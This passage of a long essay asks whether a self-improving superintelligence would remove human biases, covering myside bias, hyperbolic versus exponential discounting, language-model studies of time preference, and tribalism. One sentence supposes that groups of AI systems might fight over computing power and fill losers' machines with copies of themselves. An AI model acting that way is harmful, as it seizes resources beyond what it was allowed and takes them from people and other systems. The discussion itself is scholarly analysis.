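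Myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of what one already believes, seems to have almost no relationship with intelligence. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak reached this conclusion in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), a review of research that used several methods. In one experiment, American students were more willing to ban a dangerous German car from American roads than to say that Germany should ban an equally dangerous American car. The more able students showed the bias about as strongly as the others.

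One experiment suggested that ability could even make bias worse. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) asked about 1,100 American adults to interpret a table of made-up results. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while among patients who did not use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75 per cent of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with 84 per cent of those who did not, but the cream looks successful because 223 is the largest number.

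People who were good with numbers were more likely to get this right. Other participants saw the same kind of table with labels about gun control and crime. For them, skill with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than the least numerate did. Kahan and colleagues called this motivated numeracy and proposed that people check a first impression carefully when they dislike it and accept it when it suits them.

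Later studies have cast doubt on the finding that more numerate people are more biased. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) did not confirm it in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) reported the same result from a large, representative American sample in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. These studies remove much of the reason to think that ability strengthens political bias, but they don't show that ability weakens it.

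The human evidence counts against the idea that greater intelligence alone removes bias, at least within the human range. It shows that people can be very good at reasoning and still not apply that skill to their own opinions. It is much weaker evidence about self-improvement, because people do not understand their own mental "machine code" and have to rely on indirect methods such as therapy, hypnosis, drugs and exercise (Omohundro 2008). An intelligent person who keeps a bias may be unaware of it, unable to remove it or content to have it, and the studies do not distinguish between these possibilities. A fairer test would need people who wanted to lose a bias and could edit the part of the brain that produced it, which nobody can do yet.

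## Temporal discounting

For impatience, we can work out on paper what a mind would change if it could edit itself. Economists describe impatience with a discount function, which is the weight an agent gives to a reward depending on how long it must wait. If a reward a week away has a weight of 0.8, the agent values 100 units in a week as much as 80 units now.

### Two discount functions

An exponential discounter multiplies a reward's value by the same factor, *d*, for each day of waiting, so a reward *t* days away has a weight of *d*^*t*. If *d* is 0.9, each extra day removes a tenth of the remaining value.

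A hyperbolic discounter gives the same reward a weight of 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* sets how steeply the weight falls at first. If *k* is 1 per day, waiting until tomorrow halves the reward's weight. But waiting until day 11 instead of day 10 only lowers the weight from 1/11 to 1/12, a loss of about 8 per cent.

| Wait | Exponential weight (*d* = 0.9) | Hyperbolic weight (*k* = 1 per day) |
|---|---|---|
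| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1 day | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 days | 0.35 | 0.091 |
| 11 days | 0.31 | 0.083 |
| 100 days | 0.00003 | 0.0099 |

People's answers look more like the last column. *Exponential discounting anomalies*, a chapter of an online text on behavioural economics, reports how large a later prize people said they would need in order to give up $15 today. The median answers were $30 after three months, $60 after a year and $100 after three years. An exponential discounter who wanted the money to double in three months would want it to keep doubling every three months, to $240 after a year and more than $61,000 after three. The actual answers imply yearly discount rates of 277, 139 and 63 per cent. The value people put on a later prize falls even more slowly with delay than a single hyperbola predicts, since *k* would have to drop from 4 per year for the shortest wait to about 1.9 for the longest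 to fit their answers.

### How a preference reverses

Suppose a hyperbolic agent with *k* = 1 per day must choose between 100 units on day 10 and 110 units on day 11. On day 0, it values the first at 100/11, or 9.09, and the second at 110/12, or 9.17, so it plans to wait. On day 10, it values the 100 units at 100 and the 110 units, still a day away, at 55, so it takes the 100. This is a preference reversal, a change of choice between two dated rewards caused only by the passing of time.

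Many people do the same. Lattimore and Hutter's *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) gives the example of people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but who choose the $100 once 30 days have passed and they can have it immediately. The pattern also holds for unpleasant things. Dasgupta and Maskin's *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* uses an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, in which someone must spend either seven hours on a tax return on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. In February most people would choose the seven hours, but at the end of March they would rather put it off.

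A dealer can exploit these reversals. Suppose the agent holds a promise of 100 units on day 10. On day 0 the dealer offers to swap it for a promise of 110 on day 11, and the agent accepts. On day 10 the dealer offers 56 units immediately for the new promise, which the agent now values at 55, so it accepts again. It receives 56 on day 10, when it would have received 100 without trading. The agent would prefer the 100 on both day 0 and day 10, so the reversal is a vulnerability in Omohundro's sense and not just a change of taste.

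The economist Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that exponential discounting is the only kind that avoids preference reversals, provided that the weights depend solely on the length of the wait. An agent choosing today between rewards on days 10 and 11 compares the weights for waits of 10 and 11 days. When day 10 arrives, it compares the weights for no wait and a one-day wait. To stay consistent, it must find the same ratio between the weights both times. The same holds for every other pair of neighbouring days, so the weight must fall by a constant factor with each day of waiting.

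Lattimore and Hutter proved a more general result for agents whose weights can depend on more than the length of the wait. Such an agent avoids reversals in every possible situation exactly when the weights it uses at a later time are the original ones multiplied by a single number. In effect, an agent that avoids reversals gives each calendar date a fixed weight. Those weights can follow any pattern. For example, an agent that counted every day until the end of 2050 equally and cared about nothing after that would be consistent.

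They also show how badly an inconsistent agent can do. One example is a machine that may collect a reward only once. The reward is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on, always rising but never reaching 1. The machine counts the present step and the next one equally and ignores everything later. At the first step, it plans to collect at the second because 2/3 is more than 1/2. At the second, it plans to collect at the third because 3/4 is more than 2/3. It keeps postponing forever and gets nothing. An exponential discounter with *d* = 0.9 would value the first three rewards at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6075, and the fourth at 0.583, so it would collect at the third step.

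Programs that play games by looking a fixed number of moves ahead have the same flaw in principle. Lattimore and Hutter think it rarely does serious harm because few games offer rewards that keep improving in this way. They also prove that slightly inconsistent weights, such as those caused by rounding errors, do an agent only slight harm. A self-improving machine might therefore leave a small inconsistency alone if it were hard to fix.

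### What the agent would change

On day 0, the hyperbolic agent wants the 110 units and can foresee that its later self will take the 100. People in this position look for ways to restrict their own later choices. Strotz described people who save for Christmas in accounts that don't allow early withdrawals, because they know they would otherwise spend the money on a summer holiday. Dasgupta and Maskin cite an experiment by Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green in which pigeons also learned to commit themselves in advance to the larger, later reward.

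An agent that cannot commit to a plan can still take its later choices into account. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent may take 4 units now, or take 1 unit now and continue. If it continues, it will choose at the second step between 3 units at once and 1 unit followed by 3 more at the third step. Today it gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, so the patient plan is worth 2 + 1 + 6 = 9, while taking 4 units now is worth 8. But at the second step it will give the second and third steps weights of 3 and 1, making the impatient choice worth 9 and the patient one 6. The agent foresees that continuing will therefore yield only 5 by today's weights, so it takes the 4 units. It would give up anything less than one unit of value, by today's weights, to be able to commit to the patient plan.

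A machine that can rewrite its own code can change how it discounts. The simplest repair is to replace the rule that recalculates the weights every day with a fixed table of the weights calculated on day 0, which are 1 for day 0, 1/2 for day 1, 1/11 for day 10 and 1/12 for day 11. On day 10, the modified agent still compares 100/11 with 110/12, so it waits. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, it will never reverse a preference again.

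The repair leaves the agent as impatient on day 0 as it was before. Offered 60 units today or 110 tomorrow, it takes the 60, because it values tomorrow's 110 at 55. It would also rather have one unit today than 100 units on day 100, which it values at 100/101 of a unit. These choices are consistent with everything else in the table, so the agent has no reason to regard them as faults.

The modified agent will behave more patiently as it gets older. On day 10 it would turn down 60 units for 110 the next day, and by day 99 a day's delay reduces a reward's weight by only about one per cent. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes a time-consistent discount function that makes an artificial agent more far-sighted with age in this way. On day 0 the agent already wanted its later self to be patient on day 99, because days 99 and 100 were both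 remote, so it has not learned to care about the future. But on day 0 it also wanted to consume early, so it may have little left by day 99.

The outcome also depends on when the agent gains the ability to rewrite itself. If that happens on day 10 instead of day 0, it will fix the weights as they look on day 10 and take the 100 units. The first of its selves with access to the code sets the weights for all the later ones.

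An exponential discounter never reverses a preference, so it has no inconsistency for self-improvement to repair. Yet with *d* = 0.9, it gives day 100 a weight of about 0.00003, some 370 times less than the hyperbolic agent does. It would prefer one unit today to 37,000 units on day 100. Suppose it owns 100 units that would grow by one per cent a day if saved. After 100 days it would have 270 units, but on day 0 it values them at about 0.007. If it considers building a successor that counts all days equally, it can predict that the successor would save the units, which it regards as losing nearly all their value. It will decline to build the successor, for the same reason that the chess machine kept its liking for the gambit.

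Self-improvement by this route removes inconsistency but not impatience. A defender of the removal claim could reply that patient machines would outcompete impatient ones by saving and investing until they own far more. That may well make patient machines more common, but it would not give any impatient machine a reason to change.

### When the reward might vanish

Some apparent impatience is caution about losing the reward. In Dasgupta and Maskin's example, a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen may lose them all to a flock of crows. If the crows come at a known and constant rate *λ*, the chance that the fruit is still there after *t* days is *e*^(−*λt*). A bird that multiplies the value of the fruit by this chance is an exponential discounter with a daily discount factor *d* = *e*^(−*λ*), even if it has no preference for eating sooner.

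The calculation changes if the bird does not know the rate. Suppose that crows never visit half of all gardens, and have a 50 per cent chance of visiting each of the others on any given day. The fruit has a 75 per cent chance of lasting one day, just over a 50 per cent chance of lasting ten days, and almost exactly the same chance of lasting eleven. The eleventh day adds almost no risk because fruit that has survived for ten days is almost certainly in a safe garden.

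Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that this sort of uncertainty can produce the hyperbolic curve exactly. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, set out the derivation. The agent believes that the risk is constant but unknown, and that lower risks are more likely than higher ones. Its prior probability density for a risk of *λ* is (1/*k*)*e*^(−*λ*/*k*), which has an average of *k*. For any given *λ*, the chance of surviving *t* days is *e*^(−*λt*). The overall chance of surviving is the average of these chances, weighted by the prior:

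*S*(*t*) = ∫ (1/*k*) *e*^(−*λ*/*k*) *e*^(−*λt*) d*λ* = (1/*k*) ÷ (1/*k* + *t*) = 1/(1 + *kt*)

The integral runs over every risk from zero upwards. The two exponentials combine into one, *e*^(−*λ*(1/*k* + *t*)), and its integral is 1 ÷ (1/*k* + *t*). Other priors give other discount curves, and an agent that is certain of the risk discounts exponentially.

The derivation justifies the curve only as seen from day 0, so it does not show that human preference reversals are rational. If the reward is still there on day 10, the agent should lower its estimate of the risk. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives the formula for this update. With Sozou's prior, the expected risk after the reward has survived for *s* days is *k*/(1 + *ks*). If *k* is 1 per day, it falls from 1 on day 0 to 1/11 on day 10.

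The chance of surviving from day 10 to day 11 is the chance of lasting eleven days divided by the chance of lasting ten, or (1/12) ÷ (1/11), which is 11/12. An agent that has updated its beliefs therefore values 110 tomorrow at 100.83 and still prefers it to 100 today.

| When and how the agent decides | Value of 100 on day 10 | Value of 110 on day 11 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 9.09 | 9.17 | Wait |
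| Day 10, starting the curve again from scratch | 100 | 55 | Take the 100 |
| Day 10, with weights fixed on day 0 | 9.09 | 9.17 | Wait |
| Day 10, after updating on survival | 100 | 100.83 | Wait |

This works for any prior. Surviving to a given day divides the weights of all later days by the same number, which cannot change their order. This is also the exact condition in Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, so an agent that updates makes the same choices as one that froze its weights on day 0, without having to bind itself. An agent that discounts only because of risk and still reverses its preferences has failed to update. On day 10 it treats one more day of waiting as if it were as dangerous as the first, despite ten days of evidence to the contrary. A superintelligence should be good at finding this kind of error, because the error is a false belief about how often rewards disappear.

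Dasgupta and Maskin raised this objection to Sozou's model as an explanation of the tax and Christmas cases. They say that someone who updated would become more resolved to stick to her plan as the date approached. In the example above, the agent's margin in favour of waiting does grow, from 0.08 to 0.83, although the ratio between the two values stays the same. They also point out that economists use "hyperbolic discounting" for two things. One is a pattern across several choices a person makes on a single day, such as demanding proportionally less for each further year of waiting. The other is a change in one choice as time passes. The survey about $15 is evidence of the first, but it can't show that anybody was inconsistent, because nobody asked the same people again later.

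Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation relies on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose a blackbird can watch only one of two bushes. The raspberries are worth 100 and should ripen on day 10, the blackberries are worth 130 and should ripen on day 15, and on any day before those dates either fruit has a 5 per cent chance of ripening early. Crows arrive at a rate of 0.1 per day. By Dasgupta and Maskin's formula, the raspberries are worth about 50 on day 0 and the blackberries about 58, so the bird watches the blackberries. If neither has ripened by day 10, the raspberries are worth 100 and the blackberries about 91, so the bird should switch. Much of the blackberries' value on day 0 came from the chance that they would ripen early, and most of that chance has passed by day 10.

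A superintelligent blackbird would switch too. The bird learns something during the ten days, so its switch is not a preference reversal as defined here, though it would look like one to an observer who saw only the choices. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals an urge that produces such switches in typical situations but causes mistakes in unusual ones, such as an experiment with fixed payment dates.

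Poor foresight can also make a patient agent look impatient. Suppose an agent doesn't care when a reward arrives, but its forecasts of how good the reward will be get less accurate the further ahead it looks. If it knows that rewards of this kind average zero, with variance *V*, and that the variance of its forecasting error grows by *c* for each day ahead, then by Bayes's rule (with normally distributed errors) it should multiply its forecast for *t* days ahead by *V*/(*V* + *ct*). This is 1/(1 + *kt*) again, with *k* equal to *c*/*V*. A superintelligence that forecast better than people would have a smaller *c*, so it would act more patiently even if it cared about the future no more than they did.

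Fitting a curve to an agent's choices does not show which of these explanations is correct. *The anatomy of choice*, a paper on Bayesian models of decision-making, points out that we cannot learn which prior beliefs produced someone's discount rate by estimating that rate from her behaviour. The earlier case of Mia, who took $50 today over $100 next year, shows that values can be just as hard to infer.

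### Caring less about later

An agent has a pure time preference if it gives less weight to a reward just because the reward comes later, even though it is certain to get the reward and will enjoy it as much. Risk, delay in ripening and bad forecasts are separate reasons to discount a later reward, because they all give the agent reason to doubt that the reward will be as good as it sounds.

Natural selection could produce a preference of this kind, and in 1994 the anthropologist Alan Rogers estimated the discount rate it would favour. He reasoned that a benefit delayed by a generation goes to a woman's child instead of to her, and the child carries only half of her genes, so the delay halves the benefit's value to her fitness. If a generation lasts about 30 years, that value falls by roughly 2 per cent a year. By comparison, people who wanted $30 in three months to give up $15 today had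 an implied rate of 277 per cent. If Rogers's estimate is about right, most human impatience must come from something other than relatedness between generations, such as distrust of promises.

Several philosophers have argued that pure time preference is irrational whatever the discount rate. Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a person may reasonably discount a later pleasure for being less certain, but not merely for being later. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called the attitude Sidgwick rejected a "bias towards the near". He also imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and his preferences may be coherent, yet most people feel that his reasoning has gone wrong.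 If they are right, coherence isn't enough for rationality, and an agent with *d* = 0.9 could be open to the same criticism.

Meghan Sullivan defends a similar conclusion in *Time Biases* (2018). She argues that a rational person wants the rest of her life to go as well as possible and does not let arbitrary differences determine her preferences. Someone who regularly accepts a smaller good because it comes sooner can predict that her life will contain less good overall, and she can justify her choice only by the good's timing.

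The opposing view comes from David Hume, who denied that reason sets our ultimate ends. If he was right, an agent can use reason to predict what will happen next year and to check whether its plans are consistent, but not to settle how much to care about next year, any more than how much to care about music or strangers. On this view, an exponential discounter makes no mistake, and a lower rate or none would be just as reasonable. The example of the man and his Tuesdays is awkward for Humeans. They can answer that he seems irrational because we cannot imagine living that way, whereas everyone knows what it is like to want something now.

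Parfit thought the case against discounting one's own future was less simple than Sidgwick supposed. A person's memories, plans and character change over the decades, so a woman paying into a pension may have less in common with the woman who will collect it than with herself next week. Parfit allowed that someone might care less about her distant future because her psychological connections to it are weaker. She would be discounting for psychological distance, which usually grows with time, rather than for time itself. A machine that could preserve its memories and goals exactly would have less reason than people to discount this way, but one that expected to rewrite itself repeatedly might have more.

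Not discounting also creates problems for an agent that may live forever. In the example of the reward that rises from 1/2 towards 1, an agent that counts all steps equally would always gain by waiting one more step. It has no best time to collect, and if it waits as long as waiting improves the reward, it gets nothing. Lattimore and Hutter can guarantee that a best plan exists without discounting only by restricting the agent to environments where later rewards eventually dwindle.

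Sozou's curve has the same problem. Schultheis and colleagues prove that it falls so slowly that a steady reward continuing forever has infinite total value. One unit a day starting today and one unit a day starting in a thousand years would both have infinite value, so the agent could not rank them by their totals. Exponential discounting with *d* = 0.9 gives the first a value of 10 and the second a value of almost zero. These results make it less obvious that any mind that thinks clearly would be perfectly patient. They do not show that an immortal agent ought to discount exponentially, since it could compare infinite futures in some other way.

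If Sidgwick, Parfit and Sullivan are right, a superintelligence that discounted the future at a steep exponential rate would be biased by the standard of what reason requires. It could still have accurate beliefs and coherent preferences, and be very successful at getting what it wants. It would have a motive to correct the bias only if it accepted that standard.

### Discounting in artificial agents

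Artificial agents can have a discount function without any evolutionary history. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn reward, designers normally include an exponential discount factor. Fedus and colleagues explain that this factor makes some standard learning methods provably converge, and designers also adjust it to keep training stable. By Sozou's reasoning, choosing such a factor amounts to assuming a known, constant risk that the task will end at any step. Designers can also build in the human discount curve, which Fedus and colleagues approximated by training a program to estimate each action's value under many exponential discount factors at once and then combining the estimates.

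Developers don't choose a discount function for money when they train a language model to predict text, so researchers have to infer how it discounts from the choices it makes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the amount a model would value as much as $1,000 now. If that amount were $2,000 for a one-year delay, for instance, the model's weight for that delay would be a half.

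A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's discount weights closely, and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Among the models compared, the hyperbolic fit improved with model size while the exponential fit got worse. This trend covers only models whose answers produced a consistent curve, because the main analysis left out the rest.

This seems to count against the convergent rationality thesis, since the larger models were closer to the human pattern and further from the only one that is immune to reversals. The same study found that larger models were more coherent in other ways. For the largest models, fewer than one per cent of the triads sampled from 500 possible outcomes showed circular preferences. The two findings are compatible because Mazeika and colleagues measured choices made at a single time, and an agent can have a hyperbolic curve on day 0 and still never reverse if it updates on survival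 or has fixed its weights. To find a real reversal, someone would have to let a model commit to waiting, then offer it the smaller reward just before that reward became available.

Mazeika and colleagues also infer from the hyperbolic shape that these models place considerable weight on the long-term future. The shape alone does not support this, because a hyperbolic discount curve can be steep or shallow. If *k* were 1 per month, $1,000 in five years would be worth about $16 now, and if it were 0.01 per month, about $625.

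A later study by Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues measured how steeply models discount. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (June 2026) reported on Qwen3-4B, a small model whose inner workings the researchers could examine. They used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. People's answers typically imply a discount rate *k* of about 0.013 per day, at which a sum loses half its value when delayed by about 77 days. For the models in this part of the study, *k* was below 0.005, so the same loss would take a delay of at least 200 days. Depending on the comparison, people discounted three to eight times as steeply as the models.

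When the models reasoned in writing before answering, the 4-billion-parameter model became more biased towards the present and the 8-billion-parameter model became oddly patient. This inconsistency is hard to reconcile with the idea that more thought leads towards one correct attitude to time.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (January 2026) offered a version of Qwen3-4B choices with various delays and premiums for waiting, and let it reason before choosing. The longer the delay, the smaller the premium it required, as if someone asked for an extra $20 to wait a month but only $10 to wait a year. Neither discount function allows this. The larger Qwen3-8B behaved more normally and required larger premiums for longer waits, though it hardly discounted short ones. The smaller model chose between gambles almost exactly according to their expected value, but its reasoning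 about probability had not carried over to time.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could take a deadline into account. In 960 prompts, a model chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. In the key prompts, the model needed the money within one to five years, so the larger sum would come too late. Qwen3-4B still picked the larger sum about half the time. Its choice depended mostly on the order of the options, and changing the size of the larger sum made almost no difference.

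Of the 30 models compared, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models did so by using a crude rule that failed when the deadline was further away. More capable models made fewer errors in this comparison. But failing to notice that money will arrive too late is a mistake about how to reach a goal, and a model that never makes this mistake could still have any discount rate.

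### Preference or imitation

These answers may not express preferences. A language model does not live through the months between two payments, and it has nothing to spend the money on. As with the disease problem, it could produce the human pattern just by predicting what people would say. Low discount rates might come from economics textbooks in its training text, or from fine-tuning that rewards sensible-sounding financial advice.

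Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's time preferences were unstable across contexts, as one might expect if the model were only repeating the most common answer. But they also found internal activity that influenced its choices. They could tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether a prompt was about the short or the long term from the activity in one middle layer of the network. Shifting the activity in a slightly earlier layer multiplied the odds that the model would favour a long-term option over a short-term one by about 3.4. Larger shifts degraded its writing.

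This shows that something inside the model represents time and affects what it chooses. It doesn't settle whether the model wants anything, because a model that accurately imitated impatient people would also need to represent impatience internally. The researchers also found that the same part of the network carried unrelated information about how reliable a chain of reasoning was, so that part isn't dedicated to patience.

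Better evidence would come from observing how models use a limited budget on a long task, such as computing time that they can use at once or save for later. An agent with a stable time preference should use its budget at a rate that matches its answers to the questionnaire. Whether the preference is real may not matter to people whose money the agent manages, because an agent that only imitates impatience will still spend their money too quickly.

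## Tribalism

The word "tribalism" covers at least three tendencies, and a mind could have one of them without the others. Suppose two villages share a river. A shopkeeper in the upper village believes that people in the lower village poisoned the fish, because all her neighbours say so. When she needs a carpenter, she hires a neighbour's son, although a man from the lower village does better work. She then votes to close the bridge between the villages, which will lose her some customers but hurt the lower village more.

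Her belief about the fish is group-driven, since she holds it only because her group does. Hiring the neighbour's son is in-group favouritism, which means treating people better because they belong to one's own group. Her vote on the bridge shows hostility to outsiders, because she accepts a loss to harm them.

### Believing what the group believes

The shopkeeper has never tested the river herself, but she can reasonably rely on her neighbours' word if they are usually right about fish, because their agreement is then evidence. By the standard of accuracy, she is biased only if she gives their word more weight than their reliability warrants, or gives outsiders' word too little. If both villages are right about the river 80 per cent of the time and she listens only to her own, she ignores equally reliable evidence from the other.

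Agreement within a group is also weaker evidence when its members copy one another. If nine people are each right 80 per cent of the time and judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but only 80 per cent of the time if eight of them repeat what the ninth says. Copies of an AI model share many of their errors, so a superintelligence that polled nine copies of itself and treated their answers as independent would be overconfident. It would have a reason to correct this, since overconfidence makes plans more likely to fail.

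Group-driven beliefs can be coherent. The shopkeeper may have a whole set of false beliefs about the lower village that fit together, and they may even serve her ends. Dan Kahan, who led the motivated numeracy experiment, has argued that one person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate but can lose her friends if they disagree with it. However, such a person values her friends' good opinion, and the false belief is only a means of keeping it. She would lose nothing by knowing the truth if she could still keep her friends.

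Most people would find it hard to pretend for years that they share their group's false beliefs, so sincerely holding those beliefs can help them, as it helped the hunter who overrated himself. A superintelligence whose thoughts nobody else could read would have no use for such beliefs and some reason to look for them in itself. If people are any guide, it would have to look deliberately, because myside bias has almost no relationship with intelligence.

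### Klee, Kandinsky and a few pence

Even a trivial grouping can produce in-group favouritism, as the psychologist Henri Tajfel showed in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970) with 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from a Bristol school. The boys first estimated how many dots had flashed on a screen. The researchers then told each boy privately whether he was in the group that guessed too high or the group that guessed too low, but they had really assigned the groups at random. Each boy then sat alone and divided small sums of money between two others, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could never give money to himself.

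When both recipients belonged to the same group, the boys divided the money about equally. When the recipients came from different groups, most boys gave more to the member of their own. Psychologists call this a minimal-group experiment because the groups have no history, shared interests or contact.

In a second experiment, 48 boys said which paintings they preferred from pairs by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The researchers again formed the groups at random while telling the boys that the groups reflected their taste. One of the grids offered 13 pairs of payments, including these five:

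| Recipient | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the boy's own group | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Member of the other group | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |

A boy who only wanted to help his own group would choose 19 for it and 25 for the other group, which also gives the highest total. Choosing 7 and 1 gives his own group 12 units less but puts it furthest ahead. Tajfel found that the boys leaned towards putting their own group ahead, even though it meant less money for it. Wanting to help their own group cannot alone explain this, but the boys need not have felt ill will towards the other group, because a boy who wanted his side to win would make the same choice.

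The boys did not need any false beliefs to choose as they did, so their favouritism does not fail the standard of accuracy. Favouritism that follows an arbitrary label is harder to reconcile with coherence. Suppose that a boy favours whichever group he is in, and a dealer charges 1 unit to move 10 units from one group's fund to the other's. On Monday the boy is in the Klee group and pays to move 10 units into its fund. On Tuesday the researchers transfer him to the Kandinsky group, and he pays to move the 10 units back, so he has spent 2 units and left both funds unchanged.

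This resembles the preference reversals of a hyperbolic discounter, except that the cause is a change of label rather than the passing of time. A machine with the same tendency could prevent such losses by giving up favouritism. It could also prevent them by permanently fixing its loyalty on the group it belonged to on Monday, just as the discounter can freeze its weights on day 0, but becoming coherent in this way would make it more stubbornly partisan.

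### How generosity and war could spread together

People sometimes favour their own group, or harm another, even when doing so leaves them worse off. *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016) discusses the hypothesis that these two tendencies, "in-group love" and "out-group hate", evolved together, and traces the idea back to Darwin. The best-known model of how this could happen is in *The coevolution of parochial altruism and war* (Choi and Bowles, 2007).

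*Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* describes a model in which each agent has two separate preferences. An agent is either altruistic, meaning it accepts a personal loss to benefit its group, or selfish. It is also either parochial, meaning it avoids peaceful dealings with other groups and provokes fights with them, or tolerant.

Neither altruism nor parochialism does well alone. Tolerant altruists provide benefits that selfish members enjoy without contributing, so the altruists leave fewer offspring. Selfish parochial agents miss the gains from dealing peacefully with outsiders, and they leave the fighting to others. Agents that are both altruistic and parochial have both disadvantages, but only they fight, and groups with many of them tend to win wars and take over the losers' territory.

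Some invented figures show how this can outweigh the disadvantages. Suppose that 80 of the 100 members of group A and 20 of the 100 members of group B are parochial altruists, or half of the total. In the next generation, their disadvantage reduces them to 76 in A and 16 in B, or 46 per cent overall. Then A defeats B, kills half its members regardless of type, and fills their 50 places with its own offspring, of whom 38 are parochial altruists. B's territory now holds 8 + 38 = 46 of them. Together with the 76 in A, that makes 122 out of 200, or 61 per cent, even though their share fell within both groups before the conflict.

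Choi and Bowles simulated 20 small groups over thousands of generations. The populations usually ended up either selfish and tolerant, with little war, or altruistic and parochial, with frequent and deadly war. Choi and Bowles conclude that altruism and parochialism could have evolved together under conditions that early humans probably faced. The simulations do not show that this happened, and archaeologists disagree about how common war was at the time.

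In the model, selection links generosity to hostility, but an agent can have either trait without the other. A mind that could edit itself could therefore remove its hostility and keep its generosity. Tolerant altruists do badly in the model because free riders exploit them and they win no territory, but a superintelligence without rivals might not face either problem. If many groups of AI systems fought over computing power and the winners filled the losers' machines with copies of themselves, selection could again favour parochial altruism.

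Whether a superintelligence would want to delete its hostility depends on what the hostility is for. If it is a means of defence, the agent would have no use for it once the threat was gone. Better evidence would weaken hostility that rests on false beliefs, such as the shopkeeper's belief about the fish. But as with favouritism, evidence would not change an agent that valued outsiders' suffering for its own sake.

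### Loyalty to a friend

Someone who finds hostility ugly and group-driven belief foolish may still hesitate to give up favouritism, because friendship seems to depend on it. Suppose Ruth's friend Daniel is accused of stealing from the charity where they both work. Because he is her friend, Ruth is certain he is innocent, and she spends her evenings helping him. Another colleague she barely knows faces the same accusation, and she does nothing for him.

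Suppose first that Ruth loses only the bias in her beliefs. She looks at the accounts and concludes that Daniel probably took the money. She has lost nothing that she valued about him, and she can still sit with him, find him a lawyer and help him pay it back. She may even help him more effectively, since a defence that assumes he is innocent could go badly wrong.

If Ruth loses her partiality instead, she cares about Daniel and the other colleague equally. She spends each evening wherever it will do the most good, so Daniel has lost a friend and sees her only when he needs her more than anyone else does. By the values she has before the change, this is a serious loss, and she would refuse the change for the same reason the chess machine refused to delete its liking for the gambit.

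The philosophers Simon Keller, in *Friendship and Belief* (2004), and Sarah Stroud, in *Epistemic Partiality in Friendship* (2006), argue that a good friend is slower than a stranger to believe bad things about someone, even when the evidence is the same. If so, judging Daniel accurately would make Ruth a worse friend.

Much of what they describe is conduct, though. Ruth can hear Daniel's side first, look hard for an innocent explanation and refuse to pass on rumours, all without believing anything her evidence doesn't support. Her knowledge of his character is also evidence. That leaves only the confidence in him that goes beyond her evidence. Most people would not want to keep that confidence if they knew it was unfounded. If Ruth did value it for its own sake, she would after all lose something by being accurate.

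Impartialists, who hold that everyone's interests count equally, reply that Ruth shouldn't mind losing her partiality. William Godwin defended an uncompromising version of this view in his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). If he could save only one person from a fire, Godwin would choose Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings would benefit thousands, over a chambermaid, even if she were his own mother. He asked what magic there was in the pronoun "my" that could overturn an impartial judgement.

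Most later impartialists are less strict. They point out that friendships make people happy, and that Ruth knows Daniel's needs far better than a stranger's. They therefore think she can give equal weight to everyone and still spend most evenings with him.

Partialists answer that the visits would no longer mean the same thing. In *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories* (1976), Michael Stocker imagines a hospital patient who thanks a visitor, then gradually realises that the visitor came only because he thought it was his duty. Bernard Williams similarly argued that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger has "one thought too many" if he first has to work out that morality permits him to save his wife. Daniel wants Ruth to come because he is Daniel, not because a calculation favoured him that night.

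An impartialist can allow Ruth to stop calculating, on the grounds that people who act from affection do more good in the long run. But Ruth would still have to be ready to give up the friendship if it stopped serving the general good, and partialists think that a friend would not be ready to do this on those terms. Neither side accuses the other of a factual error or of incoherent preferences. They disagree about whether the fact that Daniel is her friend gives Ruth a reason that nobody else has, and a more powerful mind would not discover the answer by checking itself for contradictions. (Whether the evolutionary history of partiality counts against it is a separate question.)

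### Allies and friends

A superintelligence with no others like it would have no tribe of peers to share beliefs with or fight for. This would protect it from some kinds of tribalism, but it could still be partial, for example towards the company that built it or the people it first worked with.

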